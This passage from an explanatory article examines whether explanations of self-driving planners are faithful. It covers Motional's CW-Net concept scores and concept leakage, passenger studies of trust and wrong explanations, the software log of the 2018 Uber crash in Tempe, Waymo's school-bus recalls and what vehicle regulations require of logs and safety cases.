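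In the third case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, they began engaging self-driving mode from lower speeds. A later analysis showed the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input lacked suitable features for cyclists, and the planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system overrode the planner and braked.

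This is the most valuable of the three cases, because the analysis confirmed a dangerous fault that good driving had hidden. The low score alone would not have established the fault, because the classifier has a recall of 77% and so misses many concepts that apply. An engineer would have to investigate each low score. The preprint also attributes the fault to missing input features in its account of the test, while its conclusion suggests too few training scenarios with cyclists or an ineffective training loss. More training scenarios would help little if the planner's input contains no usable information about cyclists.

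### From one driver to 120 participants

The track tests show how one driver's beliefs and behaviour changed, but there was no comparison driver without the dashboard. The driver might have become more careful for other reasons, such as seeing the cyclist test repeated or noticing what the researcher was interested in.

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the control group saw generic ones so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for instance that the cone had caused the stop.

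Participants' mean agreement with the mistaken belief was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without (standard deviations 1.63 and 0.89). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Cohen's d was 1.58, which means the two means were about one and a half standard deviations apart. If the ratings in each group followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen participant with CW-Net's explanations would have agreed less with the mistaken belief than one from the control group about 87% of the time.

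The effect is large, but the task made that likely. Someone who has just read that the car is "close to another vehicle" has an obvious reason to doubt that the drop-off zone made it stop. A false explanation that named another cause might have lowered agreement just as much. A third group given false but specific explanations would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanations being correct.

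A better test is to have people predict what the system will do next, as in the OCTET study, because a misleading explanation should make predictions worse. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies using driving recorded in Las Vegas, but the article does not give the size of the improvement.

### What causal faithfulness covers

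Motional claims that the explanations are useful and that they identify what caused the car's behavior. Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it," and Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

The claim is well founded because the reward layer receives only the concept scores, so anything that influences the choice between candidates must do so through them. A driving VLA's reasoning text comes with no such guarantee, since researchers could often rewrite it without changing the trajectory much.

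But the concepts govern only one step, the planner's choice from a list of candidates. The generator proposes those candidates before any concept score exists, so if every candidate stops, the car will stop whatever the scores are. Other systems can also intervene after the planner has chosen, as happened with the cyclist, when no concept caused the car to brake. CW-Net's explanation of the planner's choice may therefore differ from the reason the car moved as it did.

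The reward layer can choose between candidate trajectories only if at least some concept scores differ between them. Yet a label such as "close to cyclist" seems to describe the scene, which is the same for every candidate. The scores must therefore also contain information about the trajectories. That may be harmless when the concept naturally depends on the path, as closeness to another vehicle does, but in other cases the score may mean something quite different from its name.

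### Information that leaks through the scores

CW-Net borrows from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then compute their output from the concepts. Researchers have known for several years that such models can pass extra information through the concept scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept leaks information about the output $Y$ if

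$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true label and $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score. The score then reveals more about the output than the concept itself does.

Suppose a car has to stop in half of all scenes, whether or not another vehicle is close. The true label "close to another vehicle" then provides 0 bits of information about stopping. A classifier could nevertheless learn these scores:

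| Scene | Concept score |
|---|---|
| Vehicle close, car has to stop | 0.95 |
| Vehicle close, car can drive on | 0.85 |
| No vehicle close, car has to stop | 0.15 |
| No vehicle close, car can drive on | 0.05 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but its exact value always encodes whether to stop, and the reward layer can use that 1 bit of information. A driver who sees 95% in one scene and 85% in another would probably assume the classifier was a little less sure the second time.

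Parisini and colleagues demonstrate leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a task whose answer is yes if either concept is true. When they trained the whole model together and gave the concept labels little weight, the score for the first concept became a strong predictor of both the second concept and the answer. A model that learned the concepts separately and rounded its scores to 0 or 1 could not leak in this way. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm the model's performance. The paper gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

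CW-Net has several of the features that encourage leakage. Its scores are continuous, and its list of scenario types almost certainly leaves out information the planner needs. If joint training also adjusts the concept classifier to reduce errors in the choice of trajectory, as it usually does, it can push the classifier to encode extra information in its scores.

The test results also suggest that the reward layer uses information in the concept scores beyond what the concepts' names describe. If it used only the named concepts, a precision of 23% should have made the driving worse, yet performance stayed within 1% of the original. The exact scores probably contain much of the information in $z_i$ that the original planner used. Training a reward layer on the true labels, or on scores rounded to 0 or 1, would show how much of the performance depends on that information.

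The percentages may omit some of the information the reward layer receives. In the preprint's formulas, the reward layer uses raw scores, called logits, and a softmax or sigmoid function (or both) converts them to probabilities. A softmax gives the same percentages when every logit rises by the same amount, so logits of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 5 and 4. The reward could differ between these two cases even though the dashboard would look the same. A sigmoid would avoid this problem because it converts each logit separately.

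### How harmful is leakage?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary. Nobody can label every concept that matters for a real task, so a model restricted to the labelled ones will be less accurate. Leakage can make up for the missing concepts, and people can still correct a leaky model by changing its concept scores if it has been trained for such corrections.

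This is a good argument for letting a planner use information that has no label, since a more complete dashboard would not justify worse driving. But Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that nobody can fully reconstruct a model's reasoning from an incomplete set of concepts, whether or not the model leaks information. For CW-Net, this means that "approaching stopped vehicle" may be only part of the reason for a stop, which is a weaker claim than Motional's.

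A low leakage score would not show that a model relies on its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108 for leakage of information about the task. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Changing the concept scores and watching the output is more informative. Parisini and colleagues call performance under such interventions the only robust indicator of interpretability in a concept bottleneck model. At the spot where the cone had stood, an engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for every candidate and see whether the planner drives on. In the cyclist test, the engineer could raise "close to cyclist" and see whether the planner chooses a safe trajectory. The three track cases changed the surroundings or the car's position but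 not the scores, so they don't show how either concept affects the planner's choice. Amplifying sparse autoencoder features in another planner gave weak results, which is a reason not to assume that changing the scores would change the choice.

### Which vehicle was too close?

A concept score does not identify an object, even when it has no leakage. "Close to another vehicle" could refer to any car in a row of parked cars, or to several of them together. An engineer investigating an unnecessary stop would want to know whether one badly parked van was enough to cause it.

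CW-Net is unusually well suited to answering that question because its planner receives a list of objects. An engineer could delete the parked cars one at a time and in groups, then record the changes in the concept score and selected trajectory. If deleting the van lowered the score and let the car continue, the explanation could name the van. If the score fell but the car still stopped, the concept probably did not cause the stop. In the cone case, the same procedure could show which listed object, if any, the planner was treating as a stopped vehicle.

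Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the scene resembles training scenarios with a stopped vehicle, but not why. They suggest combining it with their earlier method, PW-Net, which compares a situation with specific examples from training. A similar example might help an engineer guess which feature of the scene was responsible, but the engineer would still need to remove that feature to confirm the guess.

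### Wrong explanations for correct driving

Passengers cannot run such tests. They see what the car does, hear or read an explanation, and may have only seconds to decide whether to rely on it. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how passengers react when the car drives correctly but the explanation is wrong.

The researchers made 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives in CARLA and showed them to 232 people online. The scenes included a pedestrian jumping into the road, an object falling off a vehicle ahead and a merge onto a busy highway. Every participant watched nine scenes in three versions each. The car drove identically in all three, and the explanation appeared on the dashboard and was spoken aloud.

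When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right. After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control.

| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
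|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The results exclude three scenes in which the researchers later noticed flaws in the driving.

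The severity of the mistake also mattered. Within the third version, wrong actions that would have caused an accident if the car had carried them out lowered satisfaction by 0.46 points more than harmless ones, and confidence by 0.45 points more.

Participants may have been reasonable to lose confidence in the driving when the explanations were wrong, though this surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misclassified the pedestrian, which could matter at the next crossing. If a separate program had written the explanation, the mistake would be much weaker evidence about the driving. Participants had no way of knowing which was the case, and the researchers allow that people could be right to connect the wrong explanations with the driving.

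The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because participants saw each scene three times with contradictory explanations. A passenger on a real trip would see a scene once and might be looking at a phone. The participants were also young, with a mean age of 23.6. However, their general trust in autonomous vehicles did not change measurably between the start and end of the session, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

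A more basic limit on what these results mean for explanation methods is that the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and counted them as "accurate" if they matched the scene. Participants could not tell whether an explanation matched the reason for the car's decision, so the study measured how they reacted to its plausibility. On Motional's track, "Stopping, a cyclist is ahead" would have sounded accurate and might well have increased confidence, even though the planner was about to hit the cyclist.

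### Showing passengers what the car detects

A display can also show only which road users the car has detected, without giving reasons. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested an augmented-reality display of this kind. Semantic segmentation assigns each part of the camera image to a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian, so that software can highlight road users in the passenger's view. The researchers tested the display in a simulation with 32 participants and on a real driving video with 41. It improved participants' situation awareness, or their understanding of what was happening around the car, while their mental workload stayed low.

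*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) found no change in trust. This need not count against the display, because someone who understands the traffic better may conclude that their earlier level of trust was about right. A highlighted cyclist also shows only that the perception system detected the cyclist. The same highlight would have appeared on Motional's track, where perception worked but the planner failed.

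Displays that show more of the car's processing have had mixed results. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, found that people liked displays of the predicted situation least. People who disliked a display also rated the car's abilities lower, which resembles the effect of the wrong explanations in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Overall, the researchers saw signs that participants trusted the car too much.

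Passengers may also react badly to explanations that reveal minor errors. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and played spoken explanations during the drives. Some explanations were vague enough to conceal the perception system's mistakes, while others, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", were specific enough to expose them. With specific explanations, people felt less safe and more anxious when the perception system made many errors than when it made few.

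Many such errors, like mistaking a van for a bus, do not affect the driving. A passenger gains nothing from becoming anxious about them, particularly in a car without controls. An engineer or a remote operator would want to see the same errors, because the next misclassification might matter. Vague explanations would keep the passenger calm even when anxiety was warranted.

### More trust or better-calibrated trust

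Trust is well calibrated when people rely on the car only where it will perform well. An average trust rating can't show this. Suppose a car handles 90 of 100 situations correctly and would fail in the other 10. One display reassures its driver so much that he never takes over, even in those 10 situations. Another leads its driver to take over 20 times, including in 8 of the 10. The first display would probably get the higher trust rating, but the second would prevent 8 failures, with 12 unnecessary takeovers.

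Earlier studies of displays that show the car's uncertainty illustrate why a rise or fall in trust is hard to interpret. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* describes one study in which a simple human-like symbol increased trust and another in which abstract bars decreased it. With the bars, people also took control sooner. If the car was about to reach its limits, the lower trust may have been appropriate. CW-Net's percentages could raise or lower trust, depending on how the dashboard presents them and how well people understand them.

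By this standard, Kaufman and colleagues' participants relied on the car too little, because it drove correctly in every scene and most would have taken control even with accurate explanations. But someone who always relied on the car would have made the right choice every time without reading any explanations. The experiment can therefore show that wrong explanations make people less willing to rely on a car that is driving well, but not whether accurate explanations help them notice when a car is driving badly.

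An experiment on trust calibration would need to include drives in which the planner is about to fail, and count both the failures people catch and their unnecessary takeovers. It should also compare faithful explanations with equally convincing ones that misdescribe the planner. Motional's cyclist tests come closest among these studies, because the driver became more careful around a planner that warranted less trust. But they involved one driver and no control group, and a safety system prevented any collision.

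## What crash investigators and regulators ask for: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On Motional's track, a separate safety system braked for a cyclist whom the planner would have hit. An Uber self-driving test vehicle had no such backup when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. It was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

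The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Uber gave the agency the software's records, which included its classifications of the pedestrian, its predictions of her path and its planned actions.

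### The last six seconds

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane. Radar detected her first, and lidar supplied all the later classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
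| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to follow that lane. Whenever the object's class changed, the software did not use the tracking history and treated the object as new. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

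Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second. If the software detects her at 0, 1.5 and 3 metres, it can predict that she will be at 4.5 metres a second later. If it discards the first two detections because it now classifies her as a bicycle, the remaining one fits a stationary bicycle just as well as a moving one. In Tempe, keeping the same class for a moment did not help much, because the software then predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane with the traffic.

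At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the direction she was heading. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer avoid her that way, and it classified the situation as an emergency for the first time.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this pause because it worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

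After the pause, the software would brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

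The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition of the hazard. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, the deceleration would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. Removing the pause would therefore have achieved little unless the braking limits were also raised.

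The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. Even a complete account of the software's decisions would therefore have explained only part of the crash.

### What investigators could read from the log

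The log was enough for investigators to establish, without an attribution method, that the sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, that the software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and that until 1.5 seconds before impact it had predicted she would stay out of the car's way.

The car had begun to slow slightly before the software recognised the emergency, and the log also showed that it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction. Without the log, someone watching a video could easily have concluded that the car was reacting to the pedestrian.

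Investigators could not tell from the log why the classification kept changing. The NTSB writes at one point that the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. That does not fit the NTSB's own description of the software. According to that description, being away from a crosswalk affected a pedestrian's predicted path but not the classification, and the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk as long as it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

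The bicycle may have confused the classifier. An engineer could test this by deleting the bicycle's points from the recorded lidar scans and running the classifier again, much as OccAM's Laser does with random groups of points.

Finding out what would have prevented the crash also requires running the software again. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But by then Uber had changed both the path prediction and the emergency braking, so the simulation does not show which change was necessary. Running the original software with only the tracking history restored would have been more informative.

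Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

### The same crash without an object list

Some end-to-end planners, such as UniAD, still produce detections and forecasts that a company could log. A planner that goes straight from camera images to a trajectory would leave investigators with the images, the planned trajectories and perhaps a reasoning trace.

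Investigators could erase the pedestrian from the images and run the planner again. If the trajectory stayed the same, they would have good evidence that the planner was not responding to her. But they would not know whether it had failed to detect her, had mistaken her for a stationary object, or had expected her to move along the next lane. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities using Uber's log, which matters because each calls for a different fix.

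The test would also require the exact software version, the images from every camera and the car's recent motion. If the planner samples its trajectories at random, as Alpamayo does, investigators would need repeated runs to separate the pedestrian's effect from random variation. They could also train a small network to detect signs of a pedestrian in the planner's internal values. If the network succeeded, it would show that the planner had information about the pedestrian, but not that the planner had used it.

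### Waymo and the stopped school buses

The public may learn much less about an incident when nobody publishes a log like Uber's, as a more recent investigation shows. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car approached from a side street while a school bus was stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off.

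In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The software is designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a Waymo vehicle was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

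This explanation is specific enough to test, but the recall report contains no logged classifications or predicted paths. It does not identify which vehicle the software registered as blocked by the car in any incident, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. Waymo's explanation in an earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, was vaguer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the collisions resulted from how the software detected the object or how it responded, which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault.

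If Waymo's explanation for the school buses is right, a bus could first make the car stop and then make it drive on. Leave-one-out removal could miss both effects. If an engineer compared only the plans at the moment the car set off, the bus might score close to zero, because the car drives on with the bus present and would never have stopped without it. A better test would keep the bus in the scene and change the software's prediction of what the bus was about to do.

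Waymo finished updating its vehicles on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a violation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

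The question suggests that the software had noticed a possible school bus but was unsure about its signals. The wrong answer may well have been decisive, but a heatmap of the camera images would not show it. To test whether it was decisive, an engineer would have to replay the incident with the answer changed to "Yes". The preliminary findings do not mention such a test or give a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

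In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused those later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo's original explanation may still be correct for the earlier incidents, but it evidently did not cover every reason its cars pass school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though incidents could have happened without a citation.

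### What the rules require

The main rules require records of what happened, evidence that the system is safe overall, or both. None prescribes an attribution method or requires a company to show which object caused a particular decision.

| Rule | Recorded data | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | Crash reports | No |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Time-stamped events | Audit of the safety concept |
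| UN text on automated driving systems in general | Yes | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Yes | Assessment of the safety concept |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Possible condition of authorisation | Not spelled out in the Act |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It concerns the system as a whole, so a company could have a good safety case and still be unable to explain a particular crash.

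The US order covers crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation of Waymo because of a media report.

UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs events such as the system's activation, a request for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. For some events it also stores a reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. These entries would not have included the changing classifications that explained much about the Tempe crash.

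The EU's AI Act applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Vehicles remain under type-approval law, which sets the conditions for selling a vehicle model, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include automatic logging and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. They do not currently create a duty to explain driving decisions, but they could eventually lead to one.

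The UK Act requires self-driving vehicles to drive safely and legally, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Much of the detail, including what data companies must share, depends on further regulations.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is guidance rather than law. It includes explainability among the properties of an AI system that can matter for safety, and it calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. An attribution could be part of that evidence, but it would add little unless its faithfulness had been tested.

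NHTSA came closer to asking for attribution in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses. The agency asked for video of each incident, along with renderings of the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users. It also asked for a "brief explanation" of the decisions that led to a collision or potential violation. If the video and renderings did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to show which other elements of perception or planning influenced the decision.

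For a system that logs its objects and predictions, such renderings could be as useful as Uber's records were in Tempe. A company whose planner has no intermediate outputs might submit a heatmap or a reasoning trace, but the letter includes no test of whether that explanation is faithful. NHTSA could ask the company to rerun the recorded incident with the bus's signals off, then with the bus's predicted movement changed, and report what the car would have done each time.
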